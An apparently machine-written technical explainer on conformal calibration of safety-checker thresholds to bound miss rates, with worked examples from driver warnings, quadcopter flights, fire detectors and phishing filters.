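# Conformal calibration of classifier thresholds to control miss rates

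## Checkers, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing a classifier's cut-off, or *threshold*, from labelled examples so that its error rate stays below a stated level. The guarantee holds however the classifier works, and for small samples as well as large ones. In safety work the classifier is a *checker*, a learned model that scores each input, output or action, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. The checker flags a case if its score is at or above the threshold and passes it otherwise. The error that usually matters most is passing an unsafe case, and conformal methods limit how often that happens.

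### Why a learned checker replaces a written rule

An engineer can write down the permitted voltage range of a power line and test it exactly, but many other safety conditions are hard to state as a formula. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that must slow down at a stop sign. To prove that a neural network obeys this rule, someone would have to specify, in pixels, what a stop sign looks like at every position and angle. Anyone who could do that could program the detector directly, without machine learning. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same point about correctness in general.

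Xie and colleagues get round the problem by training a second network to recognise stop signs. Their rule is that the driving network must brake if the second network detects a sign. A proof of this rule can cover infinitely many images. But when the second network misses a sign, the rule does not apply, and the car can drive on without violating it. Xie and colleagues advise training the second network on different data from the driving network to avoid systematic errors.

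Harmful language is at least as hard to define. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) studied guardrail classifiers, which screen what goes into and comes out of a language model. They had no written definition of harm, so they used 10,000 toxic texts to represent it and drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of those texts. In all three classifiers they tested, the boxes contained points that the classifier would let through. Nobody can turn such a point back into a text, so some of the points may not match any prompt a person could type. Still, good test results had not ruled these points out, and the definition of harm was itself a sample of examples.

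When a checker is used in place of the rule, any safety claim based on it must account for the checker's errors. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) shows this in a power-grid controller that uses a fallback whenever a learned classifier rejects a proposed action. In the paper's analysis, every failure during execution corresponds to a misclassification, so the probability of failure is at most the probability of misclassification. A bound on the second is therefore a bound on the first, and without one little can be claimed about the system's safety. Such a bound is also weaker than a proof about a written rule. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) contrasts a formal verifier, whose guarantee is exact throughout a defined domain, with a classifier, which gives a statistical estimate for the distribution it was trained on.

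### Counting the errors

The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe cases that the checker passes (the false-negative rate). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases that it flags (the false-positive rate). Statistics papers often use the terms type I and type II error instead, and which one is the miss depends on how each paper numbers the classes.

An artificial example from Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, makes the two rates easy to count. With its scores reversed and shifted so that high means suspicious, safe cases score around 0 and unsafe cases around 2, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 500 cases of each kind, the expected counts are these:

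| Threshold | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, passed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 318 | 182 | 25 | 475 | 36% | 5% |
| 1.00 | 421 | 79 | 79 | 421 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.35 | 475 | 25 | 182 | 318 | 5% | 36% |

A threshold of 1.00 makes the fewest errors in total. Lowering it to 0.35 catches 54 more unsafe cases but causes 103 more false alarms. The checker's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its catch rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the checker along this curve, so reducing both misses and false alarms requires a checker whose scores better separate safe and unsafe cases.

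Total error is a poor measure of a checker when unsafe cases are rare. Tong and colleagues also worked with historical data on state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of one. A checker that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time and miss all 60. A useful bound on misses therefore has to be a *class-conditional guarantee*, one that holds among the unsafe cases alone.

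False alarms are also a problem, and a bigger one when the cases a classifier looks for are rare. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to human analysts each day, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750.

### Why hitting the target on a validation set guarantees nothing

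Suppose the target miss rate, α, is 5%. The usual practice is to score a validation set (labelled examples kept for tuning) and take the highest threshold at which no more than 5% of the unsafe examples get through. This is called the plug-in threshold because it uses the observed miss rate in place of the true one.

Tong and colleagues tested the practice in the artificial example above, where the true miss rate of any threshold is known. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 points, about half of them unsafe, and chose a plug-in threshold from each set. Every threshold met the 5% limit on the data used to choose it, but only about half had a true miss rate within the limit.

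This happens because of sampling variation. At the threshold whose true miss rate is exactly 5%, a sample of 500 unsafe cases contains 25 misses on average, give or take about 5. If the sample happens to contain 20, the chosen threshold will be too high, and if it contains 30, the threshold will be lower than necessary. These two errors are about equally likely, so the true miss rate exceeds 5% about half the time. In this set-up, it would mostly fall between 3% and 7%. More data narrows that range, but the chance of exceeding 5% stays near one half however large the sample is.

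Cross-validation did no better. The authors split the unsafe examples into five parts, measured the miss rate in each and averaged the results, and about half of the thresholds again had miss rates above the limit. This is expected because, with no model to retrain, the average miss rate over five equal parts equals the miss rate on the whole set. In another simulation, they chose thresholds from ROC curves drawn from separate test data, taking the next stricter threshold when none gave a miss rate of exactly 5%. About 30% of these thresholds still had a true miss rate above 5%.

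How much this matters in practice varies. Bista and colleagues, who bound false alarms rather than misses, tuned thresholds on validation emails for a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a fine-tuned BERT model, a small language model whose scores took 1,176 distinct values, the rate on test emails was 0.8%. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, it was 4.0%. Chance can hardly explain that gap, because with 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set it would move the rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Ties are the likelier cause, because Claude returned only 11 different scores and a threshold therefore had to flag or pass large blocks of emails together. The plug-in threshold can work well, but its user can't tell beforehand from the method whether it will.

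### The other meaning of "calibration"

Accurate probabilities would not be enough to solve this problem. Machine-learning researchers also use the word "calibration" for making probabilities accurate, which is different from calibrating a threshold. In their sense, a model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a 20% probability of being unsafe, about 20% are unsafe, and likewise for every other probability. This property is desirable, but a model can have it and still be useless as a checker. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every case the same probability, the overall average. Such a model can't distinguish unsafe cases from safe ones.

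This kind of calibration doesn't fix the threshold either. Two common tools are temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities with a single fitted number, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Neither can reverse the order of two scores or separate two that are tied. When Bista and colleagues applied each to Claude's scores, the false-alarm rate stayed at 4.0%. Conformal calibration leaves the scores unchanged and sets the threshold using only their order, so the scores don't have to be probabilities.

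### Separate data, and the assumption that joins them

Conformal methods need labelled data split into separate sets. Developers fit the checker on the *training set*, then choose the threshold on the *calibration set*, which played no part in training. They use the *test set* only after both are final, to measure how the checker and threshold perform together. A model tends to do better on examples it has trained on, so if developers chose the threshold on the training set, the unsafe examples there would score higher than new unsafe cases do. The threshold would then be too high, and the checker would miss more new unsafe cases than the calculation allowed.

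Bista and colleagues describe five steps in order: train the checker, validate it, freeze it, calibrate it on fresh data, and deploy it. Any later change to the checker requires calibrating again. Their calibration set held 2,000 legitimate emails and no phishing because they wanted to bound false alarms. Bounding misses instead requires a calibration set of unsafe examples. The number of these examples, n, is often small because unsafe events are rare or costly to collect.

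The calibration set is linked to future cases by *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration examples and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this, but independence is not required. For example, if all the legitimate emails from two archives are shuffled together and then split into a calibration set and a test set, the assumption holds because the shuffle makes every order equally likely.

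Calibrating on one archive and testing on another breaks exchangeability, because the order of the emails is no longer arbitrary. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the error rate may or may not rise. Bista and colleagues tested this with emails from the Enron company and the SpamAssassin collection. When they calibrated BERT on Enron for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the rate on SpamAssassin was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when both sets came from SpamAssassin. Some other pairings of model and archive stayed under 1%.

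### What the three methods promise

*Split conformal prediction* chooses the threshold from the ranks of the held-out calibration scores. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s, originally to attach sets of plausible answers to a model's predictions. Applied to unsafe examples, it guarantees that a new unsafe case has a probability of at most α of passing the checker, provided the case is exchangeable with the n calibration examples. This is an *average guarantee* over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can still produce a threshold whose true miss rate is above α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method amounts to aiming for an observed miss rate of α − (1 − α)/n, slightly below the plug-in method's target of α. With 500 unsafe examples and a 5% target, that allows 24 misses where the plug-in method allows 25. The guarantee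 holds even for a bad checker, but a bad checker raises more false alarms.

Some misses are partial. A program that outlines tumours in medical images may find most of a tumour and overlook the rest, and its user may want to limit the overlooked share. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the average guarantee to such losses. The method, also called conformal risk control, keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below α, provided that the loss has a known maximum and moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. If the loss can both rise and fall, the guarantee fails, and the paper gives examples in which the expected loss is arbitrarily close to its maximum. For a loss that counts a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, the method gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

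*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that doesn't need the one-way condition and gives a stronger guarantee about the calibration set in hand. The user chooses an error limit, α, and the allowed probability, δ, that the calibration set leads to a setting that breaks this limit. For each candidate setting on a list, the method tests the hypothesis that the setting breaks the limit, correcting for the number of tests. It keeps the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. If the calibration examples are independent and come from a single source, there is a *high-confidence guarantee* that every setting it keeps has a true error rate of at most α, except with probability at most δ. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, at most one calibration set in ten would lead the user to a setting whose true error rate exceeds 5%. The user may pick any of the remaining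 settings, such as the one with the fewest false alarms, and attach a *certificate* stating that it meets the limit, along with α, δ and the assumptions. Sometimes no setting passes, and the method returns nothing.

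## A driver warning system tuned on a few dozen dangerous situations

Split conformal prediction can set a useful threshold from very few unsafe examples. Luo, Zhao and colleagues applied it to a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to come too close, in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2023, first posted in 2021). They asked whether about 30 recorded dangerous situations are enough to hold the miss rate to 5% without the system warning all the time.

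### From a predicted path to a score

The warning system uses an off-the-shelf model, *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020), to forecast where cars and pedestrians will go. The model takes in each road user's recent positions and velocities, the movements of its neighbours and, if available, a map. It returns a probability distribution over future paths. It also accounts for how vehicles move, so it does not predict that a car will slide sideways. The forecasts can still be wrong, with no guarantee about how often.

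Luo and colleagues measure the distance from the driver's car to other road users, weighted by direction so that a car straight ahead counts as closer than one equally far to the side. They label a situation dangerous if the recording shows that this weighted distance later fell below a fixed limit. When the system must decide whether to warn, it has only a forecast, so it uses the weighted distance computed from that forecast, called the *surrogate safety score*. Reversing the sign turns this into a checker score, which is higher when the predicted distance is smaller.

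Calibration uses only the situations that became dangerous, which makes the guarantee class-conditional. The developer takes the forecast's score for each of these n situations and chooses the threshold from those scores. Because safe situations play no part, dangerous ones can be more common in the calibration set than on the road, so a team may deliberately collect extra ones. Luo and colleagues simulated this by deleting safe examples from the calibration data, and the error rates barely changed. The dangerous situations still have to resemble those that drivers will meet, so a set collected only at junctions would not support a guarantee for motorways.

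### The rank argument

The method sorts the n unsafe scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The checker then misses a new dangerous situation only if that situation's score is below the threshold.

To find the probability of a miss, we add the new score to the list, which gives n + 1 scores. We assume for now that no two are equal. Because the situations are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest) to n + 1. It is below the threshold exactly when it is among the k lowest of the n + 1 scores, so the probability of a miss is k/(n + 1). This is at most α because k is at most α(n + 1).

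The bound still holds when scores are tied. The checker flags any score equal to the threshold, so such a tie can't cause a miss, and the probability of a miss is then at most k/(n + 1).

For a target of 5%, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Unsafe examples, n | α(n + 1) | k | Threshold | Miss probability without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.95 | 0 | None: flag everything | 0% |
| 19 | 1.00 | 1 | Lowest unsafe score | 5.0% |
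| 30 | 1.55 | 1 | Lowest unsafe score | 3.2% |
| 39 | 2.00 | 2 | Second-lowest unsafe score | 5.0% |

With 19 examples, the threshold is the lowest unsafe score, so the checker catches every calibration example. It misses a new unsafe case only if that case scores lower than all 19, which has probability 1/20, the target rate. With 30 examples, the threshold is still the lowest score, because 0.05 × 31 = 1.55 rounds down to 1. The miss probability falls to 1/31, so the system is somewhat stricter than its user asked for.

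With 18 examples, even the lowest score is too high a threshold, because a new case would fall below it with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. The only way to keep the guarantee is then to flag everything. In general, k reaches 1 only when n is at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 unsafe examples for a 10% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), which applies the method to checks on face photographs, gives the same minimum. At a 10% target, with fewer than nine examples of a violation, the method can never rule that violation out.

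These numbers are small because the guarantee only has to hold on average over possible calibration sets. Showing with high confidence that one particular threshold misses at most 5% takes more examples.

### Rounding, ties and too few examples

Luo and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound. The miss probability is at most ε + 1/(n + 1), where ε is a setting of their algorithm. The extra term arises because their algorithm in effect rounds ε(n + 1) up to a whole number, while the rule above rounds down. With 30 examples and ε at 5%, their algorithm lets two of the 31 ranks pass instead of one. The miss probability is then 2/31, or 6.5%, which is above 5% but within their bound of 8.2%.

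To guarantee a miss probability of at most 5%, the paper's recipe first subtracts the extra term from the target. With 30 examples, this lowers ε to about 1.8%, and the miss probability is again 1/31. The two recipes give different results only when α(n + 1) is a whole number. With 19 examples, for instance, the paper's recipe sets ε to zero and flags everything, so it needs at least 20 examples to be useful.

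Their algorithm also treats ties differently, placing a new score that equals some of the calibration scores at a random position among them. This keeps every rank equally likely, so the miss probability depends only on how many ranks pass. Flagging all tied cases would also be safe, but it can cause many more false alarms if the checker returns only a few distinct scores, as Claude did in the phishing test. But with random placement, two identical situations can get different decisions.

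Even a cleverer rule would not work well with fewer examples. Luo and colleagues prove this for rules that use only the rank of the new score among the n unsafe scores. If such a rule ever passes a case, it must pass at least one of the n + 1 possible ranks, and a new unsafe case has that rank with probability 1/(n + 1). The rule can lower its miss rate further only by sometimes flagging a case regardless of its score. If it uses the score with probability γ and otherwise flags the case, its miss rate is at least γ/(n + 1), so keeping the miss rate at or below ε requires γ to be at most (n + 1)ε. The rest of the time it flags safe and unsafe cases alike, so its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)ε.

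With 10 unsafe examples and a 5% limit on the miss rate, this means false alarms on at least 45% of safe cases. With 30 examples and a 1% limit, it means at least 69%. A better forecasting model would not help, because these alarms come from the shortage of examples. The authors conjecture that the same minimum applies to every rule, including those that use the actual values of the scores, but they prove it only for rules based on the scores' order. The minimum drops to zero when ε reaches 1/(n + 1), which is also where the simple threshold rule stops flagging everything.

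### Driving and grasping experiments

Luo and colleagues tested the warning system on two sets of recorded drives. The nuScenes data contain 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft data contain about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. The researchers drew one trajectory at random from each scene to make the examples exchangeable, because road users in the same scene affect one another. The forecasting model had been trained on one part of each data set, so they calibrated on another. They repeated each experiment 100 times, reshuffling the calibration and test examples each time, and averaged the results.

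The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 dangerous situations for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. Average miss rates were within one or two percentage points of the chosen ε and always below the theoretical bound. On nuScenes, well under 1% of safe situations set off a warning. But "dangerous" had a broad meaning here. Around half or more of the 105 scenes in the nuScenes calibration split counted as dangerous, and that many could not have involved imminent crashes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the calibration method than for how well a real collision warning would perform.

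The second application was a robot arm that picks up objects. An existing neural network takes the shape of an object and a proposed grip and predicts the probability that the grasp will succeed. Luo and colleagues treated a failed grasp as the unsafe case and a low predicted probability as suspicious. They calibrated on half of a set of simulated grasps and tested on the other half, again over 100 random splits. With ε at 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With ε at 10%, it missed 10%, and false alarms fell to 4%.

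They then deliberately made the checker worse by mixing random noise into its scores. The miss rate stayed within the bound, while false alarms increased with the amount of noise. When the scores were pure noise, the system flagged 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. The rank argument predicts this, because a random score doesn't separate failures from successes, so a threshold that catches 95% of the failures also flags about 95% of the successes. False-alarm rates are therefore a better way to compare two calibrated checkers than miss rates.

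### One driver and a whole fleet

The guarantee covers each new dangerous situation separately, so misses can still cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision. It matters more to a company with a large fleet, because many of its warnings could fail at the same time. Some dependence is unavoidable, since all the decisions share one threshold. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves that the successes and failures on new cases are exchangeable, which is a weaker property than independence.

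Luo and colleagues argue from the Lyft results that clustering is not a serious problem in practice. At an ε of 4%, the variance of the miss rate over the 100 trials was 0.0019, which they consider very low. But that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than ε. The miss rate would vary roughly this much if misses were independent and there were about 50 dangerous situations for calibration and a similar number for testing, so the variance gives no sign of clustering. The trials could hardly have shown any, because they kept only one trajectory per scene, which removed the correlations within a single drive. Those correlations are among the ones a fleet operator would worry about.

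The recordings also don't show what happens once drivers start reacting to the warnings. The system defines a situation as dangerous if it would become unsafe without a warning. After deployment, when a warned driver brakes in time, nobody can observe whether the situation would otherwise have become unsafe. The authors list the effect of warnings on behaviour as a question for future work. They suggest calibrating again if conditions on the road change for some other reason, which takes fairly little effort when about 50 dangerous situations are enough.

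### Using the same 25 failures twice

The driving system could use all its dangerous situations for calibration because its forecasting model was already built. A team that also needs unsafe examples to build its checker usually has to divide them between building the checker and calibrating it. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, found a way to use the same examples for both. They worked with quadcopters (small aircraft with four rotors) and had only 25 unsafe flights in their main simulation.

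In this method, a person watches simulated flights and stops any that look unsafe. In the main simulation, which had obstacles unknown to the flight controller, a collision ended the flight rather than a person. The system stores the aircraft's state at the moment the flight is stopped, including its position, tilt and velocity. The checker then compares each new state with the stored failures and flags it if the nearest one is close enough.

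Calibrating on training examples normally gives a misleading threshold, and the problem is especially severe for a nearest-neighbour checker because every stored failure is at distance zero from itself. Feldman and colleagues instead measure the distance from each stored failure to the nearest *other* stored failure. They rank the resulting 25 distances to set the threshold. For a target miss rate of 20%, 0.2 × 26 is 5.2, so the threshold is the fifth-largest distance.

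The proof compares this procedure with an imaginary one that adds the new failure to the 25 stored ones and measures the distance from each of the 26 to its nearest neighbour among the other 25. The imaginary procedure treats all 26 points alike, so the distances are exchangeable. The probability that the new failure's distance exceeds the fifth-largest of the other 25 distances is therefore at most 5/26, or about 19%.

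The system can't compute these distances in advance, because the new failure might be the nearest neighbour of a stored one. But adding a point can only shorten the distance to a nearest neighbour or leave it unchanged, so the 25 distances that the system computed without the new point are at least as long as those in the imaginary procedure. With a threshold based on them, the system flags everything the imaginary procedure would flag, so the miss probability is still at most 19%.

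Most other classifiers don't have this property. To get the same guarantee from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, without holding out data, a user would have to refit it 26 times for every new state. When Feldman and colleagues calibrated such models for comparison, they had to fit them on 15 of the unsafe flights and keep 10 for calibration. The lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed without flagging everything is 1/11, or 9.1%, with 10 calibration examples and 1/26, or 3.8%, with all 25. Reusing the data can make the warning system somewhat more cautious than the target requires. With an ordinary distance and no ties between pairs of points, the average miss rate can be up to 2/(n + 1) below the target, compared with 1/(n + 1) for split conformal prediction without ties.

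The authors improved the checker by also measuring how close a new state is to the nearest safe one and subtracting that distance. With this change, fewer safe flights set off an alarm, and the guarantee still holds. They built this checker 20 times, each time from 25 new unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 flights. The share of flights that crashed without a warning stayed within the limit for every target they tried. The checker also separated safe from unsafe flights better than neural networks and support vector machines did, and about as well as a random forest that gave equal weight to both classes.

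The guarantee applies to a whole flight, although the checker examines every state. The final state of an unsafe flight is exchangeable with the stored failures, so the checker flags it with at least the guaranteed probability. Checking the earlier states can only add alerts, including false ones on safe flights.

The approach also worked with camera images. One of the authors watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. With 30 of these used for fitting and calibration, average miss rates stayed below the target for all four image compression methods tested. Feldman, Harp and colleagues later used the same construction in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) to warn test pilots a quarter of a second before an aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. They calibrated on 50 unsafe simulated manoeuvres, and the average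 miss rate was again below the target.

Reusing the data does not relax the exchangeability assumption. In the obstacle simulation, Feldman and colleagues varied how often the quadcopter started on each side of the room, and this changed which obstacles it tended to hit. When the 25 stored failures included crashes on both sides, the miss rate stayed near the 5% target even if the proportion of crashes on each side changed. When all 25 came from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as crashes on the other side became more common.

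Acting on the warnings can break the assumption too. The original controller crashed in 52% of flights. Forced to avoid every state the checker would flag, it still crashed in 32% of 50 test flights, often at the corners of obstacles. These remaining crashes happened in places the checker had not flagged. A different design intervened only when the controller's planned path entered the flagged region, and then steered towards a previously recorded safe flight. Until an alert, the aircraft flew as it had during calibration, so the guarantee on the warning still applied. That version crashed in 14% of flights.

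## A fire and smoke alarm: an average guarantee and a guarantee with stated confidence

People usually calibrate an alarm once and then rely on that threshold for a long time, so a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets may not be enough. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied split conformal prediction to camera images, with far more unsafe examples than the driver warning system had. Even with that many examples, a single calibration could result in a miss rate above the target.

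### Setting the alarm

The study used two small object detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, which can run on low-power devices. Each draws boxes around what may be fire or smoke and gives every box a confidence between 0 and 1. Both were already public, and their developers had trained them on D-Fire, a collection of 21,527 images. Sandireddy used only the 4,306 images that D-Fire's creators had set aside for testing. The unsafe cases are the images that contain fire or smoke. The rest often show scenes that people could mistake for either.

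An alarm needs one score per image, and Sandireddy compared three ways to compute it from the boxes. The *max* rule takes the highest confidence of any box. *Noisy-OR* combines the confidences of the three most confident boxes, so several weak detections can add up to an alarm. The *area-gated* rule ignores boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the image and then applies the max rule.

With the max rule and a fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. At 0.25, another common choice, they missed 4.3% and 2.3%. A user would need labelled images to know these rates.

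Sandireddy then chose thresholds with the rank rule from the driver warning system, taking the k-th lowest score among n fire and smoke images, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Each trial split the 4,306 images at random into two halves of 2,153. The fire and smoke images in one half set the threshold, and the other half served as the test. Over 200 trials, the average miss rate was 9.8% to 9.9% for a target of 10%, 4.8% to 4.9% for 5%, and 0.9% to 1.0% for 1%. The false-alarm rates differed much more:

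| Detector and rule | False alarms, 10% target | False alarms, 5% target | False alarms, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, max | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n, noisy-OR | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n, area-gated | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s, max | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s, noisy-OR | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s, area-gated | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

False alarms rise sharply at the 1% target because a few fire and smoke images are almost impossible to catch. For YOLOv8n, the four lowest-scoring of these images all scored zero because the detector found no box in them, even at a confidence of 0.001. Only a threshold of zero would catch them, and that sets off the alarm on every image. The area-gated rule adds to the problem because some images contain only a tiny distant fire or a thin plume.

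The guarantee applies to fire and smoke images as one group. At the 5% target with the max rule, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke alone, which a lower miss rate on images with flames offset in the average. That is a drawback in an early-warning system, because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

### The true miss rate of one threshold

Those averages come from 200 calibrations, whereas an operator would have only one. The detection rate varied between trials with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so the miss rate in an individual trial could exceed the target. Some of that variation comes from measuring misses on a limited number of test images. The rest comes from the threshold, which the calibration set determines and which has a true miss rate that nobody can observe directly.

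We can work out exactly how this rate varies between calibration sets if the calibration examples are independent draws from one source and no two scores tie. An unsafe case's *position* is the share of all unsafe cases that score lower than it does. The threshold's position is its true miss rate, because the checker passes the unsafe cases that score below the threshold. Positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of unsafe cases have a position below 0.05, for example. The true miss rate is therefore the k-th smallest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

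For the k-th smallest number to exceed some rate x, at most k − 1 of the n numbers can lie below x. Each lies below x with probability x, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

P(true miss rate > x) = Σ C(n, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. A rate with these probabilities has the *Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution*. The density at x is proportional to xᵏ⁻¹(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because k − 1 of the numbers must lie below x and n − k above it. The mean is k/(n + 1), which is the miss probability from the rank argument.

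The average guarantee limits only this mean. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the tail of the distribution determines how often an unlucky calibration set occurs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if scores can tie, the Beta distribution gives an upper bound on the chance of exceeding any given miss rate.

With 59 unsafe examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the third-lowest score, since 0.05 × 60 = 3. The miss rate then averages exactly 5% across calibration draws. It exceeds 5% in draws where two or fewer of the 59 examples come from the lowest-scoring 5% of unsafe cases. The probabilities of zero, one and two such examples are 4.8%, 15.1% and 23.0%, so about 43% of draws produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of unsafe cases.

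As with the plug-in threshold, more data makes the excess smaller but not less frequent:

| Unsafe examples, n | k | Draws with a true miss rate above 5% | Miss rate exceeded in one draw in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 43% | 10.3% |
| 199 | 10 | 46% | 7.8% |
| 999 | 50 | 48% | 6.2% |

The fire study fits this pattern. Sandireddy doesn't report how many fire and smoke images were in each half, but about a thousand per half would produce the reported spread of one percentage point at the 5% target. The calibration and test halves would then each contribute about half of the variance. An operator with that much data could expect a true miss rate between about 4% and 6%, which may be close enough.

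Low targets require much more data for the same relative accuracy. In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) built a checker that tests whether an image came from a particular certified image generator. They limited false alarms rather than misses, but the mathematics is the same with the classes exchanged. With 10,000 calibration images and a target of 0.5%, the true false-alarm rate falls between 0.37% and 0.65% in 95% of draws of the calibration set. With a target of 0.1%, the range is 0.05% to 0.17%, so the true rate can be 70% above the target.

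### The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

A user who wants protection against an unlucky draw can choose a lower rank. Tong and colleagues, who showed that plug-in thresholds break their limit about half the time, proposed a method for choosing it, the *Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm*. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. "Umbrella" refers to the range of classifiers the algorithm covers, which is any classifier that produces a score. Tong and colleagues describe it as limiting type I error, which here means misses. With scores running from safe to suspicious, the steps are:

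1. Divide the unsafe examples at random into two halves. Train the checker on one half together with the safe examples.
2. Score the n unsafe examples in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate v(k), the probability that the true miss rate exceeds α if the threshold is the k-th lowest score. This is the binomial sum above with x = α.
4. Find the largest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
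5. If desired, repeat the whole procedure with new random halves and let the resulting checkers decide by majority vote.

Step 4 takes the largest acceptable k because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms. The proof covers a single split, so the authors rely on simulations for the majority vote. In those simulations, the miss rate stayed under control and false alarms became fewer and less variable. If the checker already exists, as the fire detectors did, all the unsafe examples can be used for calibration.

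With 59 examples and both α and δ at 5%, v(3) is 43%, v(2) is 20% and v(1) is 4.8%. The algorithm therefore sets the threshold at the lowest score, whereas the average rule used the third-lowest. The miss rate then averages 1.7%, well below the limit, but the stricter threshold causes more false alarms. As a rough guide, tightening the target from 5% to 1% quadrupled false alarms for the YOLOv8n fire detector with the max rule. With only 59 examples, there is also a risk that one of the images scores zero, in which case the alarm would never stop.

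More data brings the two rules closer together. With 199 examples, the algorithm chooses the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth, and the miss rate averages 2.5%. With 999, it chooses the 39th instead of the 50th, and the miss rate averages 3.9%. At least 95% of the algorithm's thresholds met the 5% limit on the simulated data where about half of the plug-in thresholds had failed.

### How many examples a high-confidence guarantee needs

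The lowest unsafe score is the strictest threshold the algorithm can choose. It breaks the limit only if none of the n examples comes from the lowest-scoring α of unsafe cases. Each example avoids that region with probability 1 − α, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For this to be at most δ, the calibration set needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, the result is 58.4, so the smallest usable set has 59 unsafe examples. The average guarantee needed 19 for the same 5% limit. A 10% limit with 95% confidence needs 29 examples, and a 5% limit with 90% confidence needs 45 (Tong and colleagues print these two figures the wrong way round). A 1% limit with 95% confidence needs 299.

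It is not always possible to collect this many examples. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a set of lung cancer data with 181 patients, of whom 31 had mesothelioma. To guarantee with 95% confidence that a test misses at most 5% of mesotheliomas, doctors would need almost twice that many mesothelioma patients for calibration alone. The paper also gives a formula for the threshold that requires no minimum number of examples, for cases where the measurements in each class follow bell curves with the same spread and correlations. The guarantee then holds only for data that meet these assumptions.

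The other option is to accept a weaker limit. The data on state-led mass killings contain only 60 unsafe cases. Using half for calibration gives 30, which is enough for a 10% limit with 95% confidence but not for a 5% limit. For a random forest on these data, Tong and colleagues suggested that an even looser limit, 20% on misses with 90% confidence, is reasonable if analysts want a false-alarm rate of at most 40%.

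### An upper bound on the miss rate

We can also get a high-confidence guarantee from a count of misses. Suppose we fix the threshold in advance and the checker then misses m of n unsafe examples. To see how high the true miss rate could be, we calculate the probability of m or fewer misses among n examples for each possible rate p. If that probability is below δ, p is too high to be plausible. The largest p for which the probability is at least δ is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Whatever the true miss rate is, the bound falls below it with probability at most δ.

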